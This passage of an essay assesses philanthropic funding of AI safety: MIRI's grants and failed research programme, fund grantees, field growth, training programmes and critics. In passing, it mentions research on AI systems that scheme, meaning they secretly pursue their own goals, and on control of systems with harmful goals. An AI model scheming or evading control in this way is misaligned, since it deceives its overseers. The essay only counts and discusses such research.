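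More fundamentally, most of the advisers did not believe that solving these problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a judgement that ten years later looks like the most perceptive in the review.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. This could be true, though it sounds like an excuse. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time if it hadn't. A donor who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance of real progress only from 50% to 46% after the bad review. But if experts can't tell good work from bad, as MIRI's defence implies, donors have very little to go on either.

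Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It chose the amount partly for the message it would send. Its reasons for making the grant included uncertainty about its verdict, MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The grant is therefore not evidence that the research was good.

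MIRI (2016) announced that this grant, its largest so far, and a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson would help it double its research team again. So the money probably added researchers, which is the second step from a donation to a lower risk. The reviewers' doubts were about the next two steps.

### Larger grants and a research programme that failed

Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough reassessment after two years and said it would probably need a stronger case to renew its support then, but it did not wait the full two years.

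| Year | Grant to MIRI | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 | A middle figure, despite strong doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | One very positive review; aimed to cover about half of the budget |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | $1.33 million | Combined the judgements of a committee |
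| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | Covered roughly 60% of the budget, together with the rest of the 2019 grant |

The 2017 increase depended largely on one researcher's review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes the reviewer as an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety, and the review as enthusiastic. Although its advisers were still sceptical on balance, Open Philanthropy now felt more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

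In the invented example, an enthusiastic review is four times as likely if MIRI has made progress, so it would raise the chance of progress from 46% to 77%. That would justify a much larger grant. The review deserves less weight if Open Philanthropy had asked many people, since anyone who asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. The reviewer also endorsed work MIRI had already finished, while most of the new money paid for something else.

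MIRI began a new research programme in 2017. Nearly all modern AI uses gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors and tends to produce systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI hoped to find a different way to build AI, so that its reasoning would be easier to follow. It kept most of this work private by default.

The largest grant, made in April 2020, originally included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but his partnership with Open Philanthropy later fell through. According to an update to MIRI (2020), other donors covered his share, so MIRI received the same amount. Delo's money would therefore have made almost no difference to MIRI's budget.

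That December, eight months after announcing the grant, MIRI reported that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

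The cost of the failure is hard to estimate. MIRI spent at least $5.4 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020, but some of that paid for other research and, in 2020, for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The other research continued. Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical description of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how a reasoner should proceed when none of its hypotheses is true. Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe AI, including several based on ordinary machine learning.

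Outsiders could not have predicted the failure from published results, because there were few. At the end of 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. Open Philanthropy's annual support had meanwhile grown from $500,000 to about $4.4 million, counting the rest of the 2019 grant. That growth was not a reliable sign of success, since support was highest just before MIRI gave up.

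### MIRI's turn to public communication

After several years of looking for a better approach, MIRI stopped making research its main priority. Bourgon (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to learn how to make AI safe in time. ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger, so MIRI would now focus on persuading governments to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people.

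MIRI could afford to change direction because of earlier gifts. It took in $25.6 million in 2021 and spent $6.8 million, according to Intellispect, a website that compiles tax filings. Most of that income was the cryptocurrency from Buterin and the anonymous investor. The surplus was enough to cover almost three more years at that rate of spending, and MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025. In 2024 its income was only $1.53 million, according to ProPublica, so its reserves paid for most of that year's work. Someone who gave in 2021 to support mathematics may in effect have helped pay for a publicity campaign.

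The main product so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views. MIRI said several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

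Sales and views are easier to count than mathematical insights, but they don't show that the risk has fallen. For that, someone has to change their mind and then do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Public concern about AI was rising in 2025 for many other reasons, so comparing opinions before and after publication would give the book too much credit. A fairer test would be to show an interview to a random half of a group of volunteers and question everyone a few months later. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* mentions that the Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, had already measured how well one of Yudkowsky's magazine articles worked, with fairly good results.

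Another commenter thought the new strategy would probably do harm by achieving little in politics while discouraging people from technical research. MIRI planned to hire somebody to measure which kinds of communication work. This is encouraging, but the hire would have been more useful before the book came out.

### What a donor to MIRI should conclude

One failed research programme does not prove that funding MIRI was a mistake, since hits-based funders expect most of their grants to fail. But nobody publicly recorded a probability of success in 2017, or said what MIRI should have achieved by 2019 if the programme was going well, so the public can't tell whether the funding was a bad bet or a good one that was unlucky.

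The most useful missing comparison is between MIRI and other researchers who could have received the money. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support from 2016 to 2020. In 2016 it said it expected to give good academic groups in the field roughly $500,000 a year, so the same money would have supported one such group for 29 years, or six for almost five. Open Philanthropy could have asked its reviewers to read those academics' papers alongside MIRI's, removing names where possible. That would have shown whether MIRI's work was unimpressive for the money or the reviewers were hard to impress.

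MIRI's top priority has been, at different times, community-building, mathematics, a new kind of AI engineering and public campaigning. A general donation is therefore mostly a bet on its leaders' judgement. That suits a donor who wants Soares and Yudkowsky to drop ideas that stop looking promising. Both deserve some credit for admitting failure so plainly. A donor who wants a particular kind of research would do better to give to a named project, or to a group that is less likely to change its priorities.

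Small donations to MIRI's recent fundraiser may also have just reduced the amount a large donor gave. By January 2026, MIRI had counted a little over $1.6 million in donations from its December fundraiser, so even with the match it was about $2.8 million short of its target. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million, which MIRI said was to complete the fundraiser goal. If that donor based the amount on the gap, another $5,000 from a small donor in December would have made the anonymous gift $5,000 smaller. MIRI doesn't say how the donor chose the amount, but it is suspiciously close to the gap.

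Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The two gifts together were about seven times the total from some 350 individuals. The gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, or more than $10 million if it grew quickly. After those gifts, another $5,000 was unlikely to determine whether it hired anyone that year.

### Nuño Sempere and the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

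Organizations that receive large grants publish annual reports, but a person given $40,000 to study AI safety at home may publish nothing. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had happened to people who received such grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. He chose the fund partly because its grantees had passed a fairly high bar and formed a clearly defined group.

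Sempere investigated each grant using public information and consulted few other people. He did not contact outsiders directly because that would have cost much more and because he wanted to see how far an assessor could get without doing so. Two or three years had passed since the grants, which is long enough for a paper or blog post to appear but often too short to see how a career develops.

This method makes it hard to distinguish a quiet success from a failure. In an invented example, an assessor looks at 20 grantees and finds good work from nine, poor work from four, and almost nothing about the other seven. If all seven failed, the success rate is 45%. If all seven did something valuable that isn't online, such as useful private research or training that led to a job, the rate is 80%. The assessor might narrow this range by emailing the seven grantees, but not by rereading the same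 websites.

The ratings also depend on one person's taste. An assessor who values mathematics may admire an essay that someone else considers useless, and in a small field the assessor may know the grantees. A second assessor, working separately, would at least show how often two reasonable people disagree. If they disagreed about a third of the grants, a fund with a 60% success rate might not be better than one with a 50% rate.

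The fund made its grants easier to assess by publishing its reasons for each one in advance. In Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), however, the fund manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the explanation, and the keenest person's expectations are often too high because of the optimizer's curse. A grantee who did exactly as well as the average fund manager expected could therefore look like a disappointment.

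None of this shows what the grantees would have done without the money. Some might have written the same essays in the evenings, and others might have found a different donor. The fund itself sometimes helped find other donors, and in 2021 it passed two possible grants, totaling $120,000, to private funders.

A better comparison may come from the fund's own records. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund had already taken applications for a month when someone unexpectedly gave it about $715,000. It reopened applications for two weeks and eventually awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees, an average of about $41,700. The unexpected gift equaled more than four fifths of the amount awarded.

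The fund's managers chose the winners by a mixture of independent votes and discussion. If they kept the votes, they could identify the grants they would have made with the smaller budget, the extra grants that the gift allowed, and the applications that narrowly failed even with the gift. Comparing the first two groups would show how much worse the grants became as the money increased. Comparing the extra grants with the near misses would give a rough idea of what the grants changed. With so few people, only a large effect would be visible, but supporters of small grants usually claim a large one.

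Even a perfect study of these early grants would be a limited guide to the fund today. By the spring of 2021, the fund had a new team and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Its average grant had risen to about $61,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). The managers whose choices Sempere examined had much less money to give, and far fewer people in the field were seeking funding.

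## Whether funding made the field grow

A donor could accept that MIRI's mathematics was disappointing and still argue that the money was well spent because it helped to build a field. One researcher estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which implies growth of about 40% a year. But public alarm about AI, government budgets and hiring by AI companies all rose in the same years, so the growth alone doesn't show that donors caused it.

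### How many people work on AI safety

The 2025 figure comes from a list of organizations. Its compiler found them with Google and an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. The list has 68 active technical organizations with 620 staff, and 45 organizations with 489 staff that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

People who knew these organizations soon found mistakes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 staff, but somebody who works there put the number at about 18. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25, though one of its researchers thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research is listed twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Several Chinese institutes are missing, and so are academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. Overall,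 the total is probably too low.

The compiler also fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between 2022 and 2025, because the list has only one staff figure for each organization. For instance, the compiler seems to have counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from the company's founding in 2010.

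### How many papers they publish

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
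| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts far more safety papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The national figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. The three conferences accepted 585 safety papers in those six years, about 1% as many.

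The definitions differ considerably. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". That covers explaining a model's decisions, removing bias and handling noisy data, most of which the conference study puts in separate categories. ETO's definition is narrower in other ways. It leaves out most public policy research and would exclude an article on whether AI could destabilize governments, so many of the 489 people in non-technical work contribute nothing to its total.

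Most of the hundredfold gap, however, comes from the number of articles each study covered. The 585 conference papers were 1.9% of those accepted, while ETO's 56,000 articles were about 3% of the roughly 1.85 million AI articles implied by its national totals. ETO therefore searched nearly 60 times as many articles and classed a somewhat larger share of them as safety research. The definition of safety may matter more than these shares suggest, because a typical article in ETO's collection might apply AI to medical scans or crops and is less likely to be about safety in any sense.

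### Whether the money came first

Philanthropic funding rose from about $9 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2019, several years before the number of conference papers began rising quickly. This timing is consistent with the claim that funding caused the growth. Researchers take years to train, so people who got their first grants in 2019 or 2020 could have written some of the papers accepted in 2024.

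The release of ChatGPT fits the timing of the growth at least as well as funding does. The number of papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, and researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers 10 to 18 months after the release. Donors were reacting to the same event, so funding and papers would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

The papers offer a better test, because authors usually state where they work and thank their funders. The conference study searched the full text of its safety papers for a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. So only about 15% of the additional papers had a visible connection to the organized field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the organized field's share as "slightly shrinking". That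 seems too mild for a fall from 56% to 16%, although the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers.

The study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 150 only to about 167. Donors' share is even smaller, because the list of organizations includes AI companies. Across all years, 120 papers (about 5% of the total) credit Open Philanthropy, ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute.

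Donors can reasonably reply that if early gifts started a field that now grows by itself, most new papers should come from people they never paid. But the same figures would appear if the donors had been irrelevant. Citations could help separate the two explanations, since papers that grew out of donor-funded work would presumably cite it. The study suggests a citation analysis as a future project.

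The mix of topics is some evidence against the donors' reply. The largest subjects are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to malicious inputs (298) and deliberately provoking bad behaviour to find weaknesses (286). Companies need most of this work to sell a reliable chatbot. Agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, has 27 papers. Control, the study of how to keep a system from doing damage even if it has harmful goals, has nine, although it is the speciality of Redwood Research, one of the best-funded nonprofits.

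Some subjects that donors favoured early have done better. Papers on tests for dangerous capabilities rose from almost none to 55, and papers on AI systems that scheme or deceive rose to 34. Counts of conference papers also understate donor-funded work, much of which appears in preprints, reports and blog posts. Still, control has only nine of the 2,328 papers, fewer than one would expect if donors had set the agenda for the wider field.

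The number of AI safety articles also grew faster in China and India than in the United States, although large safety donors mostly fund groups in the United States and Britain. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors rose by 66%, while all American AI research rose by 35%. In China, safety articles rose by 365% and all AI research by 119%. Safety's share of AI research therefore grew by about a quarter in the United States and more than doubled in China. In India, the number of safety articles rose nearly sixteenfold.

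American philanthropy can't explain much of the growth in China and India. But ETO's definition of AI safety research is so broad that much of this growth may be ordinary work on reliability, which tends to increase whenever people put more AI systems to use. Other AI subjects have also grown quickly without safety donors. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts growth from 2019 to 2024 at 213% for AI in medicine and 886% for language models. AI safety research grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023.

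### Companies, governments and ChatGPT

AI companies' own teams seem to explain only a small part of the growth in papers. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Those add up to at most 232 different papers, or about 10% of the total. The three companies and Meta also employ about 10% of the field, according to the 2025 staff list. Both figures are probably too low, because companies keep some of their research private and rarely say how many people work on safety.

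The British, American and European government bodies set up since 2023 have about 135 people on the list, equal to nearly a fifth of the increase in staff since 2022. Technical organizations founded since 2023 employ 243 of the 620 technical staff. The largest are Britain's AI Security Institute (50), the nonprofit METR (31), the interpretability company Goodfire (29) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception (19). Taxpayers, donors and investors all helped pay for this growth.

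Many papers are by researchers with no visible connection to safety organizations or funders, presumably mostly at universities. ChatGPT and its successors gave them systems to experiment on and a subject that colleagues would take seriously. Donors had spent years trying to make the subject respectable, which may have made it easier for these researchers to take it up. Donors also helped pay for OpenAI in its early years and for policy groups that later advised governments. Nobody has measured these indirect effects. On the available evidence, donors probably deserve much of the credit for the small specialist field that existed in 2022, and considerably less for the surge in papers since then.

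### What training programmes report

Funding most plausibly produces researchers through training programmes. MATS, one of the best known, is a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 experienced mentors in each round. By its own count, about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organization. Apollo's founder says that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

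These results are impressive, but MATS chooses people who were likely to succeed anyway. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. The 80% therefore reflects how MATS selects applicants as well as any effect of the program.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 such programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each success. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted.

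MATS, one of the more open programmes, reported that 46% of alumni answered its survey, and that 78% of those who answered said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If none of the other alumni would have said this, the figure falls to 36% of all alumni. It also groups "possibly" with "probably", though "possibly" is a weaker claim. 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway. They might not have found a mentor, though, which stipend funding doesn't provide.

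A later MATS survey is even harder to use. MATS sent it to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 chose to respond. An unsigned analysis covers 106 of them, of whom about 68 reported publishing something after the programme. Its table lists about 101 at AI safety organizations and about 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. Its written summary instead gives the share at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more. The analysis treats the survey as an upper limit on what MATS achieved, which seems right.

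Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main aim is to speed people up, even if many would have joined the field later. He also objected to a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose fellows by lottery. He said that mentors volunteer their time and want the best people, and that MATS can't risk weakening a round when advanced AI may be a few years away. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but hadn't published the results.

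Those are fair objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters had proposed a much easier study, in which MATS would look up what became of people it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected in past rounds, much as economists have done with NIH applicants. Their jobs and publications are mostly public, although past applicants might first have to consent to their data being used this way. If 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group now work on AI safety, about 84 people in each group should be enough to detect the difference. MATS could probably find that many from two rounds.

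Someone who works on another programme, ML4Good, objected that this would miss most of the benefit, because the best three participants in a class of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined and are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on the best applicants. As with NIH grants, though, people near the cut-off matter most to a donor paying for extra places.

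### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which groups newcomers into short research projects, has been evaluated more thoroughly than most of its better-funded competitors. It paid an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess it and let the firm publish the results. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

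Arb surveyed participants and looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps before and after they attended. When someone had done more safety research afterwards, Arb judged whether they would have done it without the camp. This is much better than counting everyone who now works in the field, but the judgement is subjective and the numbers are small. If Arb found that seven of the 101 would not have done the research without the camp, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 3% to 14% for the true share.

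Arb also had a conflict of interest. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Yagudin and Arb's other director had both attended the camp. Kidd pointed out that the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. This explains the pattern, but it also suggests large donors rarely insist on public evidence.

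While raising money, the camp's organizers quoted a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Combined with Arb's 5% to 10%, that implies about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. If Arb should have counted only half as many people, each new researcher would cost $24,000 to $60,000, which would still be cheap.

### The cost of one additional researcher

A full-time fellowship costs much more per person, because it may pay for a stipend, an office and computing time. Suppose it costs $50,000 (an invented figure) and 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety. If c is the cost per fellow, r is the share who join the field and a is the share of *those* people who would have joined anyway, the cost of one additional researcher is:

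$$\frac{c}{r\,(1-a)}$$

For 100 fellows, at a total cost of $5 million:

| Share who would have joined anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $62,500 |
| 25% | 60 | $83,000 |
| 50% | 40 | $125,000 |
| 75% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 90% | 8 | $625,000 |

The cost of an additional researcher varies tenfold, depending on a share that nobody has reliably estimated. A $5,000 donation pays for 8% of an additional researcher in the top row and less than 1% in the bottom row.

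A fellowship's effect also depends on whom employers would otherwise have hired. Suppose a fellow would never have entered the field without the programme, and gets a job at a safety organization. If the organization would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, the fellowship has changed who does the research but not how much gets done. If this is true of half the additional researchers, every cost in the table doubles. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this, and finding out would mean asking employers who else they had considered.

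As Kidd says, helping people enter the field sooner has some value, but less than adding people who would not otherwise have joined. If all 80 successful fellows would have joined anyway and the programme saves each of them six months, it produces 40 extra years of research at $125,000 a year, roughly what it might cost to employ someone directly. If an additional researcher costs $250,000 and works for ten years, each year of research costs $25,000.

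Holton assumed the same ten years of work per researcher for AI Safety Camp. At $30,000 a researcher, this comes to $3,000 per year of research, or about 333 years per $1 million. He noted that the figure depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. If new researchers have only three useful years, the cost rises to $10,000 a year.

None of these figures includes the researcher's pay after the programme. At $100,000 a year, ten years of work costs another $1 million, so the $30,000 spent on training is about 3% of the total. A donor who pays for training relies on someone else to pay the rest. If a government or company does, the donation has drawn in a great deal of other people's money. If the new researchers instead apply to the same few foundations as everybody else, training more of them means more people compete for the same money.

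### Money, mentors or applicants

The main limit on the field's growth seems to have changed several times. In 2011 the Singularity Institute had trouble finding good uses for more money, as did donors in early 2022, but money was scarce after FTX collapsed.

More recently, the main shortage in technical research has been of experienced supervisors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said many talented beginners wanted to enter the field, but even organizations with money to hire had too few senior people to supervise them, so they looked for people who needed little supervision. Interviews are weak evidence of how common a problem is, and MATS chose whom to interview. But MATS exists to train newer researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of placing them.

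The shortage of mentors is plausible given the number of trainees. One estimate is that people will complete 2,000 to 2,500 AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of people the whole field employed in 2025. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of individuals is lower. At MATS's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, 2,000 fellowships would require about 1,700 mentors if nobody mentored twice in a year. Other programmes must therefore provide far less supervision or use less experienced supervisors.

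Money could probably do more to ease the shortage of mentors than the usual contrast between money and talent suggests. MATS says it doesn't pay its mentors, who are the scarcest people in its system. Paying them might not attract many more, since senior researchers at AI companies already earn a lot and have other work to do. But donors could pay research managers to take over some of the supervision, or offer salaries that attract experienced scientists from other fields. Myers's results on NIH scientists suggest that getting established researchers to change subject is expensive, so these options would cost much more per person than a training course for students.

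The shortage of skilled applicants may partly reflect the difficulty of recognizing them. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some leave places empty because too few people meet their standard. One senior researcher assessed 60 junior researchers and rated them again some time later. The two who had done best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme that rejects 97% of its applicants on evidence like this must be turning away some very good people.

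The shortage also depends on the kind of work. Dickens, who identified 77 organizations in a review commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, thinks advocacy needs both money and people. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. Experienced managers and operations staff are also hard to find, because most training programmes select for research skills.

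AI may soon change again how funding affects the field's growth. The organizations MATS interviewed expected AI agents to reduce their need for junior people to do routine technical work within two to five years. They still expected to need people who can choose good research questions and notice when an agent's work is wrong. Beginners used to learn those skills partly by doing the routine work, and a three-month fellowship can't replace much of that experience.

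Employers could settle some of this by publishing how long their vacancies stay open, how many people apply, and why searches fail. Thomas-Walters has asked for such data. If senior jobs stay open for months while hundreds of people apply for each junior one, another course for beginners will add few researchers, even if it costs little per participant.

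## How donors shape the research, and whether the money can do harm

A donor whose money brings few new researchers into the field can still change what existing researchers study. A donor can also make AI more dangerous, most directly by giving money to a company that builds it.

### How funders influence what researchers study

Grants are the most obvious way to steer a field. A researcher who needs $100,000 will usually propose something the likely funder cares about, even if nobody tells them to. AI safety has few likely funders. Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into its work on advanced AI over about two years from January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and a small, close-knit group of donors pays for training programmes such as MATS.

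Fellowships can keep influencing what a field studies after donors lose interest. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers study deception by AI systems. Donors then fund 40 new fellows a year and reserve 16 of the places for deception. After three years, 68 of the 220 researchers study deception (31%, up from 20%). If donors then stop favouring deception and allocate places in proportion to each subject's mentors, its share stays at 31%.

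A prize can get many people working on a problem for little money, because only the winners are paid. If 50 people each spend 40 hours competing for $100,000, the donor gets 2,000 hours of work at $50 an hour, and most entrants get nothing. Career advice may be cheaper still, since one conversation can influence a student's work for decades.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model, may be popular partly because of donors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Transformer also reports complaints from university language researchers that newcomers keep rediscovering old methods. Some of these academics moved into the subject anyway, partly because so many students wanted to study it.

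Hendrycks's explanation is hard to test, because companies and universities have their own reasons to understand models. Google DeepMind, which doesn't need donors, invested in mechanistic interpretability and then cut back some of the work. Donors also failed to make AI control, Redwood's speciality, a popular subject at the main conferences. Donors probably have a strong influence on the people they pay but little on other researchers, who now write most of the papers.

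The researchers whom donors fund may all make the same mistake. In 2025, researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue their own goals, to the ape language research of the 1970s, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They took the risk of scheming seriously, but warned that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers. If funders share those authors' expectations, researchers who doubt the results may struggle to get money to check them. A donor could cheaply fix some of this by paying sceptics to repeat the best-known experiments.

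### Shazeda Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed became interested in the AI safety community in 2022, when large amounts of Bankman-Fried's money were going into it. For *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), she and colleagues from Princeton studied how the community's social life and institutions sustain its ideas. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

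They concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the debates on the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. The student still reads safety papers on the same forums and eventually notices that this community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules for the field, highlights the study's observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it risks becoming a monoculture.

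The study describes a plausible way for donors to gain influence, but it doesn't measure how much influence they have. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in detail, such as AI ethics researchers, who study harms like discrimination by existing systems. Those researchers also have their own conferences, jargon and funders. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or typical of a small field.

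Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of teaching. They treated the money like any other grant and didn't look into the donor's aims. In these cases the money seems to have paid for research time without persuading the professors to share the donor's views, though the donor still chose which research to support.

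Ahmed would like the community to disclose its funding as openly as people now expect of tobacco-funded research. She said she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's links to effective altruism. Coefficient already publishes many of its grants, but a reader of a particular paper or policy brief will rarely look them up, and a line naming the funder would be easy to add.

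### Whether attention to present harms has fallen

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, is one of the best-known critics of AI safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the field to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarizes their argument that these ideas belong to a second wave of the eugenics tradition.

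AI could be dangerous even if some of the first people to say so had repellent views. Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about who gets to choose, since few of the people AI affects have any say in which risks Tallinn or Moskovitz consider most important. *Whose Safety?* makes a similar complaint about AI companies, whose safety rules come from internal discussions rather than public consultation.

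A more practical criticism is that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Ahmed recalled a lecture in which Gebru described the workers who label data for AI systems, many of them badly paid and exposed to disturbing material. Ahmed argued that politicians who spend their time on speculative dangers delay work on problems with solutions they could test now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 to plan their response to evidence about smoking. He argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the cigarette makers called for more research.

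This criticism is right only if warnings about extinction cause a change, such as more hype or a bigger role for technology executives, and that change reduces action on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps at both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase in investment, and probably for much of the talk about extinction. Companies have also been very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms.

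The best evidence about public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the participants became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the criticism, that worrying about existential risk makes people worry less about current harms. But it is weak evidence about legislators and foundations, which may care about both and still have limited time and money to divide between them.

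Safety research hasn't narrowed to extinction risk, at least in peer-reviewed work. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that it covers a wide range of risks. ETO's broad count of safety articles, which includes work on removing bias and explaining decisions, roughly quadrupled from 2018 to 2023. The absolute amount of research on present harms probably didn't fall during that time, though its share of funding or prestige may have.

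Whether AI safety donations took money from AI ethics depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. The largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, so if they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have paid for more malaria nets or vitamin A supplements rather than given the money to data workers. Competition is more likely at universities and government agencies, where the same people often decide on both kinds of work. Nobody seems to have counted hearings, investigations or public grants on each subject before and after 2023, although most of the records are public.

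### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that a billionaire's foundation was putting its own people inside the government while the government was beginning to write rules for AI. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views this crowded out.

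At $100,000 each, $10 million would pay for about 100 fellows. That would be a lot of influence for a tenth of what the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025, since a fellow may write the memo on an issue that a lobbyist would have to request a meeting to discuss.

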